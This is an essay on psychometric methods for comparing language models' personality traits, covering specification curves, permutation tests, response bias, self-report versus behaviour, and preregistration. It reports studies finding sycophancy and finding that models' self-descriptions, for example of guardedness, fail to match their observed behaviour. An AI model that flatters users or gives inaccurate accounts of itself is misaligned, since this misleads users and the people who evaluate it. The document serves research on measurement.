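| Option order | reversed | reversed | reversed | reversed | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| Extraction | probabilities | probabilities | text | text | probabilities | probabilities | text | text |
| Wording | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

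The specifications with reversed option order are all on the left half of the curve, and those with normal order are all on the right half. Marks bunch at one end like this when an analytic choice has a large effect. The marks for wording alternate from one point to the next because wording has the smallest effect. The only negative value comes from combining reversed options, token probabilities and the second wording.

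Large curves are easier to read if only some of the estimates are plotted. For the hurricane data, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted the 50 lowest estimates, the 50 highest and a random 200 of the rest. This makes it easier to see which choices lead to extreme results, but it also makes those results look more common than they are, so the caption has to explain how the estimates were selected.

The lowest and highest values are a poor measure of a curve's width, since a single odd specification can change either one. Klau, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the vibration of effects due to model, data pre-processing, and sampling*, used the 1st and 99th percentiles instead. They analysed personality questionnaires completed by people and estimated associations such as the one between neuroticism and relationship status. They divided the 99th percentile by the 1st, which works for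 odds ratios because they are always positive. For d, which can be zero or negative, it is better to subtract. The spread between analyses shrank with more participants but was still not negligible with more than 80,000.

### Why specifications are not independent observations

The specifications in a curve are variations on one another. They compare the same two models, usually on the same items, and two of them may differ only in whether the answer options are labelled with numbers or letters. A hundred specifications may therefore contain little more information than a handful, and a significant difference in 90% of them does not mean that the difference is 90% likely to be real.

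The other example in the working paper by Simonsohn and colleagues is a field experiment in which employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. All 90 specifications gave an estimate in that direction. If they had been independent coin tosses, the probability of complete agreement would have been practically zero, but the p-value for the agreement was 0.125. The researchers counted ties as half, so about a quarter of the shuffled datasets must also have had the same sign in every specification. The finding still holds up well. The median (3.1 percentage points fewer callbacks) and the number of significant results (85 of 90) both had p-values below 0.002, and they support the finding much more than the agreement in sign does.

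The percentage also depends on the list of specifications, even when the models stay the same. In the invented example, 87.5% of the values are positive. Dropping the second wording would raise the figure to 100%. Adding two more wordings that give the same results as the second would lower it to 13 of 16, or 81%. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman call this mistake the "illusion of probability".

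Another weakness of counting significant results is that almost any nonzero d becomes significant with enough runs. A curve that crosses zero will then contain significant results in both directions, so the size of d is more informative than the count.

### A joint test for two models

Simonsohn and colleagues could shuffle the hurricane names because any storm could have received any name. For two models, the closest equivalent would be to shuffle the model labels among the runs within each specification. This would test whether the models give the same distribution of answers to these particular items. With enough runs, the test will almost always find a difference, but that difference is little evidence about the trait. A claim about emotional stability should also hold for other items that measure it, so the test should treat the items as the sample.

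For each item i and specification s, after reverse-keyed items have their scores reversed, let

D(i, s) = A's mean score on item i under s − B's mean score on item i under s

The average of D(i, s) over the items is d(s). The test uses the idea that if the models do not differ on the trait, an item on which A scores 0.5 higher could just as easily have been one on which B scores 0.5 higher.

1. Choose a plus or a minus sign at random for each item.
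2. Multiply the item's differences by that sign in every specification at once.
3. Recompute d for every specification, and so the whole curve.
4. Record the median of the new curve, or another summary chosen in advance.
5. Repeat this many times, or for every possible pattern of signs. The p-value is the share of curves whose summary is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Each item must keep the same sign across all specifications. An item that favours A under one wording will usually favour A under another, and the simulated curves need the same dependence. If the signs varied between specifications, the item differences would tend to cancel out, the simulated medians would stay close to zero, and nearly any real curve would look extreme.

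Suppose that ten emotional stability items, averaged over the eight specifications, have differences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. Their mean is 0.30, which is also the mean of the curve. Using the mean as the summary makes the p-value easy to calculate. The ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs, and 70 of them give a mean at least as far from zero as 0.30, so the p-value is 70/1,024 = 0.07. Although seven of the eight specifications favour A and run noise is negligible, the difference could plausibly be peculiar to these ten items. If all ten differences had been positive, only two patterns would have been as extreme, and the p-value would have been 0.002.

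This test is an adaptation for comparing language models, not an established procedure. The closest published method is in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026). That method flips signs for whole clusters of related observations, such as repeated measurements of one person, and preserves the dependence between specifications. In this test, each item serves as a cluster.

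The test's main assumption is that if the models have the same trait level, each item's differences are as likely as the same differences with their signs reversed. Response bias can violate this assumption. Suppose A and B are equally stable, but B's raw answers are 0.5 higher on every item. Eight of the ten IPIP items for emotional stability are reverse-keyed, so D is 0.5 on those eight and −0.5 on the other two, and d is 0.30. With ten items the p-value is 0.11. With 20 items in the same proportions it falls to 0.01, and the test detects a difference unrelated to the trait. A questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items avoids this particular error.

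The test also assumes that the items are independent. "Change my mood a lot" and "Have frequent mood swings" are nearly the same item, so they should share a sign. If ten items form five such groups, there are only 32 sign patterns, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Short scales can't support strong conclusions from this test, however many specifications the study includes.

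A rejection means only that the results would be unlikely if there were no difference in any specification. Vesely and Andreella criticise specification curve analysis for supporting only this conclusion. Their method also gives a lower bound on the number of specifications with a real effect and a corrected p-value for each specification, so a researcher can pick one after seeing the results without raising the false-positive rate.

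Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, suggest another correction, which would suit a study that tests five traits at once. An e-value measures evidence for an effect. When there is no effect, its expected value is at most 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. Their procedure limits the expected share of false findings no matter how the tests depend on one another, but it may miss real effects when the sample or the effect is small.

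### Three uses on language models

Vaccaro obtained the 2,430 specifications for anchoring by crossing nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five estimation questions and two outlier rules. The outcome was an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. The index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 for humans, but for the models it ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

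Each combination of model and question has just 54 specifications, and some differ in how far away the anchor was, which changes the experiment. The two outlier rules also use the same answers, so the 2,430 points come from 1,215 datasets. Vaccaro presents the curve as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

*The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, examines language models that stand in for survey respondents. The study covered a grid of 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. It looked for the political gap between partisans seen in the real survey. The gap had a consistent direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases.

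Crainic and colleagues compared these shares with a threshold of about 49%, obtained by permuting the data. This threshold is surprisingly low for a share of signs, because shuffling a whole dataset at once often gives most specifications the same sign, as it did for the callbacks. Their permutation may have treated the specifications as more independent than they are. The direction of the gap still looks fairly robust, but on the well-posed questions the models exaggerated the real partisan gap by a factor of 1.71 to 2.17. The most influential choice varied with the topic. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5%, but the choice of model mattered most on the other two questions.

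*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the most systematic of the three. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps or calls. The analysis plan lists 29 choices open to the researcher, but the main specification curve varies only three of them (benchmark, model and the treatment of unreadable answers) across 18 specifications, and an exploratory curve varies nine across 384.

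The study's other results show that a pooled estimate can hide differences between models. One scaffold, which splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A specification curve that pools several models needs to mark which results belong to each model, or it will average out such opposite effects.

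None of these studies measured personality, and no one appears to have published a specification curve for a personality difference between language models. Huang and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they plotted their 2,500 settings per model on a two-dimensional map of the five trait scores. A specification curve would instead show d for each matching setting, one trait at a time.

### Objections from within the field

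Rohrer and colleagues have worked with the method themselves. Gelman co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Rohrer has used specification curves to argue that birth order has little effect on personality. They consider a multiverse useful for criticising a study, because it shows what else the researchers could have reported, but they are much more sceptical of using one to answer a research question.

Critics' most basic complaint is that the specifications may not all address the same question, in which case there is no reason to expect them to agree. Rognon-Vael and Rossell give an example from research on teenagers, where a specification curve suggested that the link between technology use and well-being was practically negligible. But the median combined results for television, where the link was close to zero, with results for mobile phones, where it was large.

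Researchers comparing two models can largely avoid this problem, because they design the specifications and can state the target before running any of them. They then exclude from the curve any prompt that assigns a role or changes the trait in question. The curves for anchoring and for scaffolds lack this advantage because they mix models and tasks.

Rohrer and colleagues also object that researchers must use their judgement to decide which specifications belong in the set. For example, Orben and Przybylski used a specification curve to conclude that digital technology has at most a small association with adolescent well-being. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their decisions, ran a specification curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Prompt comparisons have the same problem. *Validating LLMs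 in social science* (2026) points out that they cover a limited and arbitrary set, which reflects the researcher's own intuitions.

This objection is largely correct, and Simonsohn and colleagues concede that different experts will choose different sets. They reply that a curve at least separates disagreement about which analyses are valid from the arbitrary choice of which one to report. The hurricane finding did not hold up even when they kept the original sample and treatment of storm damage, so readers did not have to decide whether the critics were right about either. In a trait study, the researcher can publish the answer to every item under every specification. A critic can then remove prompts that seem unreasonable and redraw the curve, or test new prompts while the models remain available.

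The third worry is false reassurance, because hundreds of analyses look persuasive and few readers can check them all. In the invented example, a researcher could test 100 paraphrases instead of two and still never try the reversed order. To judge how demanding a robustness check was, it is therefore better to look at whether it included the choices that have moved trait scores most in earlier studies, such as the direction of the scale, than to count its specifications.

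Rohrer and colleagues still think the method is worth using, as long as researchers don't take it too seriously. They compare it to the textbook standard error of a poll percentage, which ignores problems such as nonresponse and misclassification and is at best a lower bound on the real error. Once the researcher has removed the noise between runs, the width of a specification curve is also at best a lower bound, because it leaves out the effects of choices nobody thought to vary.

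## Stable answers that do not measure the trait

A specification curve for the difference between two models' trait scores can lie entirely above zero even when the models have the same level of the trait, because the specifications vary only the procedure. If model A tends to pick high numbers whatever an item says, it will probably do so under most paraphrases, item orders and system prompts. On a questionnaire where high numbers always raise the trait score, A can then outscore model B in every specification.

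In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares simulated survey respondents with real ones, one model, Scout, repeated its answer about 93% of the time when a personality item appeared twice, while people did so about 73% of the time. Yet Scout contradicted itself on about 21% of items with opposite meanings. Other signs of stability can also reflect answering habits rather than the trait. The classifier that Shao and colleagues used to identify models from their answers could have been detecting such habits.

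### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues write each answer as a sum of parts:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's trait level. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b shifts every answer in the same direction, regardless of the item's content.

Let F be a model's mean answer to the forward-keyed items and R its mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal of scores. Apart from noise, F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

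θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose model A has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.6 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3 and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. A researcher would report 4.2 from the forward-keyed items alone and 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 from the reverse-keyed items alone. The table adds model B, which has no bias.

| | Model A | Model B | d |
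|---|---|---|---|
| Score from forward-keyed items only | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Score from reverse-keyed items only | 2.4 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Score from equal numbers of both | 3.3 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

A study with only forward-keyed items would rank A above B, and rewording the items would not correct the error as long as A's bias stayed the same.

The model also gives the amount of bias in any ordinary trait score. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, then

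trait score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

A bias toward agreement can distort one trait score in a profile and leave another unchanged. On the 50-item IPIP inventory, the bias cancels for extraversion, where half the items are reverse-keyed, but a bias of 0.5 points lowers the emotional stability score by 0.3 points because 80% of that scale's items are reverse-keyed.

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 instruments to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 open and ten proprietary. Five of the instruments were the Big Five scales of a 300-item IPIP inventory, and the other 24 measured attitudes to risk through questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people for the Big Five scales and 1,507 people for the risk instruments.

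Their main test uses the correlation between the two means, F and R, across respondents. The trait moves the means in opposite directions, since an anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while bias moves them in the same direction. The correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models.

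A correlation ρ converts into the share of variation between respondents that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + ρ)/2

The bias share is 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but they don't account for the result. Without them, the correlations are between 0.55 and 0.74, which still gives bias shares of 78% to 87%.

Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 across the models, and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. Researchers would normally take such values as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, which have equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the higher the share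 of reverse-keyed items, the lower the average correlation between items (r = −0.95). This relationship was much weaker for people (r = −0.41).

Some of this decline is arithmetic. After reverse-keyed items are rescored, the covariance between two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they are keyed the same way, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they are keyed in opposite ways. Bias therefore adds to apparent reliability when all items are keyed the same way and roughly cancels when the keying is balanced, so any group of respondents with some bias will show a decline. The results for balanced instruments are more informative because the consistency that remains has to come from the trait. That consistency was clearly positive for people and close to zero for models.

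The pattern held in ten prompting conditions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. The conditions varied whether the prompt included the preceding items, whether the researchers used generated text or token probabilities, and which end of the scale came first. A typical prompt multiverse would include all three choices.

*Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, a 2023 workshop paper by Dorner and colleagues, reported an "agree bias" as part of its evidence that models answer personality tests differently from people. In the larger panel, some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias is not simply a habit of agreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which is not about personality, similarly reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". Because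 the directions differ, subtracting the same correction from every model's score would not help.

### How far the finding reaches

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Meyer and colleagues, but their 81–90% figure describes variation in the forward and reverse means, not in the trait scores that a study would normally report. Neuroticism has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items on their inventory, so its ordinary score is θ + 0.1b, where θ is the trait and b is the bias. Leaving noise aside, the 84% of variation that bias makes up for this trait becomes only about 5% of the variance in that score. The finding therefore threatens scores from one-sided scales much more than scores from nearly balanced ones.

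The balanced scores have a different problem because little trait variation remains in them. With an average correlation of only 0.02 between items, the standard formula gives an alpha of 0.17 for ten items and 0.55 for 60. A long balanced inventory might therefore detect small differences between models that a short one would miss.

The bias share can also be large when the bias is small, if models differ little in the trait. Suppose the bias has a standard deviation of 0.3 among both people and models, while the trait has a standard deviation of 0.8 among people and 0.15 among models, because developers train their models towards similar behaviour. The bias share is then 12% for people and 80% for models. Similarity between models can't be the whole explanation, since most models were also more biased than people in absolute terms. Across the instruments with both kinds of item, the average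 size of the bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. But on agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models' bias was no larger than the median person's, so similarity between models may explain much of their bias share on those traits.

The evidence on proprietary models is limited because the panel had only ten of them, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families, and they were tested under only one of the ten prompting conditions. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, though less strongly than those of the open models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The open models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and half had no more than 7.5 billion. Across that range, larger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not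 significant for any trait.

Meyer and colleagues also based their main results on text generated at temperature zero. This may exaggerate the bias by turning a slight preference for "4" into a "4" every time. Given the size of the effect, they consider it implausible that sampling would change it substantially, but they did not test this.

Another possible explanation is that models misread reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model has a trait level of 4 but answers half of the reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed. Its forward mean is 4 and its reverse mean is 3, so the formulas give a trait level of 3.5 and a bias of 0.5. For a model with a trait level of 2 and the same problem, they give 2.5 and −0.5. Misreading would produce apparent biases in both directions and make the difference between the two models look half as large as it is, even on a balanced scale.

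*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used as simulated survey respondents, offers misreading as an explanation for its own results. It found that every model distinguished forward-keyed from reverse-keyed wording less sharply than people do. Meyer and colleagues, however, found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, especially within one inventory. Misreading should instead make the bias positive on traits where the model scores high and negative on traits where it scores low. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation also changed the correlations very little. Both results suggest that misreading is at most part of the explanation.

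Even a score free of response bias may not measure the trait, because the formulas count socially desirable answering as part of it. A model that always describes itself favourably will agree with "I sympathise with others" and disagree with "I insult people", and balanced keying can't distinguish it from an agreeable respondent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a possible remedy based on 98 IPIP statements. It pairs statements that are about equally desirable, so that the choice between them depends less on which is more flattering. The case for adding this format is strongest in studies that compare models on agreeableness or emotional stability, where one end of the scale is plainly more flattering.

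### Differences that remain without the bias

Some differences between models remain after removing response bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as arousal, concreteness and morality. They divided the variation in the 74.9 million ratings into four parts: what the models agreed on, each model's general rating tendency, each model's particular response to each word, and noise. The word-specific responses accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. They were also coherent, since a model's deviations on one property were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other properties than from other models' deviations.

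Word ratings are not a personality test. The share also varied, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. Still, the study shows that a model can have stable reactions of its own that are not a preference for high or low numbers. It could show this partly because it used thousands of times as many items as a personality questionnaire.

A questionnaire written for language models also seems to reduce the problem. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers. About half of the 240 rating-scale items were reverse-keyed. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times at temperature 1.0. The analysis produced five scales, each with an alpha of at least 0.93 and a gap of at most 0.22 between forward-keyed and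 reverse-keyed items.

That is much better than the results of Meyer and colleagues suggest, although the comparison has two weaknesses. An average gap across models can hide biases that run in opposite directions, and the final boldness and verbosity scales had few reverse-keyed items. Still, models can apparently answer consistently when asked about things they actually do. Contreras also tested whether those answers are true.

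### Self-description and behaviour

Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five scales. Across the 25 models, the average correlation between self-description and human ratings was only 0.09. Noisy ratings can't explain this, because human ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of a panel of language models. The clearest failure was guardedness, the tendency to refuse or hedge. People rated it more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with self-description. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Verbosity was the only partial success, with a correlation of 0.40.

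*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) matched the questions and the behaviour more closely. It turned questionnaire statements into statements about the advice a model would give, and then into 2,262 situations in which a user asks for advice. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of 4 on a 7-point scale for impulsiveness. In situations where people disagreed about what to do, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These two results are not directly comparable, since the situations may have made the impulsive action attractive. Stronger evidence against the self-ratings is that they often failed to predict how a model's behaviour ranked against that of other models.

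Studies of this gap do not all measure the same thing. *The Personality Illusion* tested 12 instruction-tuned models on tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, but only 52% of those ran in the direction known from people, which is about chance. Those analyses largely test whether a model behaves differently in runs where it describes itself differently, with 27 runs per model. If a model's self-description hardly changes between runs, the correlation will be weak even when self-descriptions correctly rank different models. The comparisons across 25 models are therefore better evidence for judging a claim about two models.

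The Big Five may also be the wrong tool for this purpose. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, addressed this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks. Big Five scores correlated with it at 0.07 at most on the same tasks.

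Part of that agreement arose because the models' earlier answers were still in their context. When the questions and the behaviour were tested in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while for honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall. A researcher who wants to predict how a model will behave with users should therefore ask the questions in one conversation and observe the behaviour in another.

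Research on values gives somewhat better results. *STONIC* (2026) ranked ten values for each of 17 model configurations using ratings, forced choices and free answers. The median correlation between the rankings from ratings and forced choices was 0.73. It fell to 0.43 between ratings and free answers, which look least like a questionnaire and most like ordinary use.

Models may describe themselves poorly because they describe AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reaches this conclusion after comparing models' predictions about themselves with their predictions about a capable AI assistant. A generic description can be fairly accurate and still useless for telling two models apart. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose the option that best described their usual behaviour in everyday tasks. They were right 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. This is weak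 evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could beat chance just by naming what most models do.

Some evidence for the gap between self-description and behaviour is weaker than it looks. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (Prama, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) compares the self-ratings of 22 models with developers' documents and known failures such as made-up facts. This can show that models rate themselves too favourably, but not whether models that rate themselves as more precise make fewer errors. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behaviour in scenarios. The largest gap was for acting rashly when upset, where models described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Taubenfeld and colleagues found the opposite error in advice, so no simple correction for flattery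 would make self-descriptions predict behaviour.

### Balancing the items and measuring behaviour

The simplest protection against response bias is an inventory with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait. Researchers who want to keep an unbalanced scale can reverse-score the reverse-keyed items, then average the means of the two groups instead of averaging all the items. For the ten emotional stability items, two forward-keyed and eight reverse-keyed, this gives each forward-keyed item four times the weight of a reverse-keyed one. If the items are equally noisy, the standard error is 25% larger than with five of each. This increase is acceptable because the method removes an error that more runs would not reduce.

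Some scales have no reverse-keyed items, and adding them would change the instrument. Meyer and colleagues therefore suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, which they describe as untested. This could separate the trait from a preference for a particular number, but not from a tendency to agree, because a model that always chooses "Very Accurate" would do so wherever that option appeared.

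A study should also report d separately for the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, since a balanced average can hide a disagreement between them. In the example of models A and B, d is 0.6 on the forward-keyed items and −1.2 on the reverse-keyed items. Under the model of trait and bias, these values imply a bias difference of 0.9 and a trait difference of −0.3. That estimate assumes that bias affects every item equally, so we should have little confidence in a ranking that changes with the keying. If d has the same sign and a similar size on both sets, response bias is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

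A claim about conduct, such as that one model is more cautious with users than another, also needs a measure of conduct. Switching from a questionnaire to a task does not remove response bias. A model that tends to pick option A will look cautious if the safer of two lotteries is always labeled A, so the labels have to alternate. Free-form answers avoid this problem but need raters, and relying only on language models to rate them is risky. For responsiveness, Contreras found that self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings and at 0.18 with people's, so a study without human raters would have made the questionnaire look far more valid.

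With only two models, the behavioural measure can support the claim about conduct but can't validate the questionnaire. If the questionnaire and the behaviour were unrelated, they would still rank A and B in the same order half the time. Validation needs many models. Contreras estimates that detecting a correlation of 0.40 with 80% power would take about 50, twice as many as that study tested.

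## Preregistration and disclosure

Balanced keying and behavioural measures protect a comparison of two models against response bias, but they also require more decisions from the researcher. A researcher who already knows that model A scores higher on agreeableness can usually find a good reason for the inventory, prompts and refusal rule that produced this result. Preregistration prevents this by requiring the researcher to post the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses in a dated public registry, such as OSF Registries, before collecting data.

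### What preregistration adds

Several other practices overlap with preregistration. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before data collection, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The table compares what each practice prevents.

| Practice | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | unnoticed changes of plan after the results are in | a weak plan, or one that earlier trials shaped |
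| Registered report | the same, and a journal's preference for positive results | choices that reviewers fail to question |
| Sharing code and data | results that nobody else can re-run | specifications the researcher tried and left out |
| Multiverse analysis | a result that rests on one specification | the choice of models, traits and summary to report |

A multiverse analysis without preregistration still lets researchers choose which results to report. Suppose a team tests six models on five traits under 40 specifications each. Six models form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on every trait produces 75 specification curves. The team could publish only a curve in which one model outscores the other under every specification. That curve would be accurate and complete, but readers would think it tested a single prediction, when the team had picked it from 75 curves for its strong result.

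Vaccaro cites findings that preregistered studies of people report smaller effects and more null results than studies that weren't preregistered. Less selective reporting would explain this, but researchers who choose to preregister may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

### Why selection is easy to hide

Vaccaro presented the anchoring simulation as part of an argument for preregistering experiments on AI agents:

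1. These experiments have very many defensible configurations, because the choices of model, prompt, settings, retries and parsing multiply.
2. Trying another configuration takes seconds and costs cents.
3. The configurations that researchers abandon leave no trace in the published paper.
4. Researchers can therefore select a configuration that gives the result they expect, perhaps without meaning to, and readers can hardly detect it.

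Experiments on language models have less protection against this than work in other fields, because they are cheap to run and allow many choices. Experiments on people also allow many choices, but recruiting participants is slow and expensive. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but they come with fixed test questions and standard metrics.

Good evidence supports the third premise. *Validating LLMs in social science* examined 27 papers in leading journals that used language models as measuring instruments, mostly to label texts. Only four reported how they turned the model's text into a number or category, and eight had refined their prompts by informal trial and error. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) write in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried.

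The resulting bias can be large. Suppose d averages zero across specifications and has a variance of 0.06, as in an earlier example. If d is normally distributed, a researcher who tries ten specifications and keeps the one most favourable to A will get a d of about 0.38 on average. With 40 specifications, the average rises to 0.53. Extra runs of the chosen specification will not correct this bias.

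### LLM hacking in text annotation

The most detailed evidence on how much selecting among analyses can change a study's conclusions comes from research on text annotation, not personality. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) replaced human labels with labels from language models in 37 annotation tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 models with five to seven prompts per task, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. They use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

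At least one configuration produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels. Where there was a significant difference, some configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases and some configuration reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, some configuration still produced a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses, and some configuration missed an effect for 68.1%.

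These percentages partly reflect the number of attempts. Testing eighteen models with five prompts each gives 90 configurations. If each configuration had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The average risk of a wrong conclusion is a better guide for a researcher who picks one configuration in good faith. This risk is half the sum of the rates of false positives, missed effects and reversed effects. For GPT-4o these rates were 26%, 32% and 4%, giving a risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, little better than the 53% for random labels.

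Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt engineering contributed less than 1% of the explained variation in errors. That figure covers only whether prompts included worked examples and how detailed they were, and the whole regression explained only 15% of the variation, so the result does not show that rewording is harmless.

Researchers who study traits in two named models cannot swap those models for others, so they have less freedom in that respect. But they also have no human labels for catching wrong answers. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering all configurations in advance and reporting every result, which suits a trait study equally well. They found that requiring several configurations to agree makes deliberate manipulation harder.

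### Vaccaro's list and template

Vaccaro lists 31 choices, in seven groups, that researchers can adjust after seeing results. The table gives examples from each group and an equivalent in a trait study.

| Group | Examples from the list | Equivalent in a trait study |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | model version, token limit | giving only one model room to reason |
| Scaffolding and environment | memory, system messages | keeping earlier items in the conversation |
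| Prompt engineering | wording, order of instructions | choosing among item paraphrases |
| Experimental design | stimuli, number of samples | choosing an inventory after trying several |
| Response processing | parsing, refusals, retries | deciding whether "4, but I have no feelings" counts as a 4 |
| Analysis | aggregation, exclusions | taking the mean or the median of d |
| Reporting | unreported pilots, omitted conditions | reporting one trait out of five |

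Vaccaro's template has fields for these choices, which researchers fill in before data collection. They give the exact version of each model, the access date, the settings and the full text of every prompt. They also report how many prompts they piloted, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. They then specify the main outcome, the statistical test and how they will treat refused or malformed answers. If the study varies prompts or models, they list all the variants and commit to reporting every result, including those that contradict the hypothesis. They also attest that data collection has not begun.

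Two trait studies show why a preregistered plan should include rules for refusals. *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles* compared four models available in April 2024 and excluded ChatGPT-4 because it consistently refused to discuss its emotions or personality. The paper discloses this, but its comparison covers only models that answered. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, the researchers repeated each item until the model returned a valid number. Under that rule, a model that refuses nine times out of ten needs an average of ten attempts per item, but its final data look as complete as those of a model that never refuses. A preregistered plan can cap retries and require a count of first-attempt refusals.

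Preregistration seems to be rare in trait studies of language models. Nobody appears to have published a count, so its exact frequency is unknown.

### Objections to preregistration

Horton, Filippas and Manning, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that preregistration works in traditional experiments because high costs already discourage repeated attempts. They write that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages repeated attempts. Re-analysing published studies is also nearly free, yet registries for such reviews now have wide support. Vaccaro's argument is sound but omits that low costs also let critics test a published result under new prompts, provided that someone takes the trouble and the model is still available.

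Researchers can try many versions of a study and then register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's remedy is to disclose the pilot history, which makes lying riskier but cannot prevent it. Even complete honesty is not enough when the registered run tests the same models as the pilot. If a d of 0.38 came from picking the best of ten prompts on models A and B, it will appear again when that prompt is rerun on them, so registering the prompt offers almost no protection against this kind of selection.

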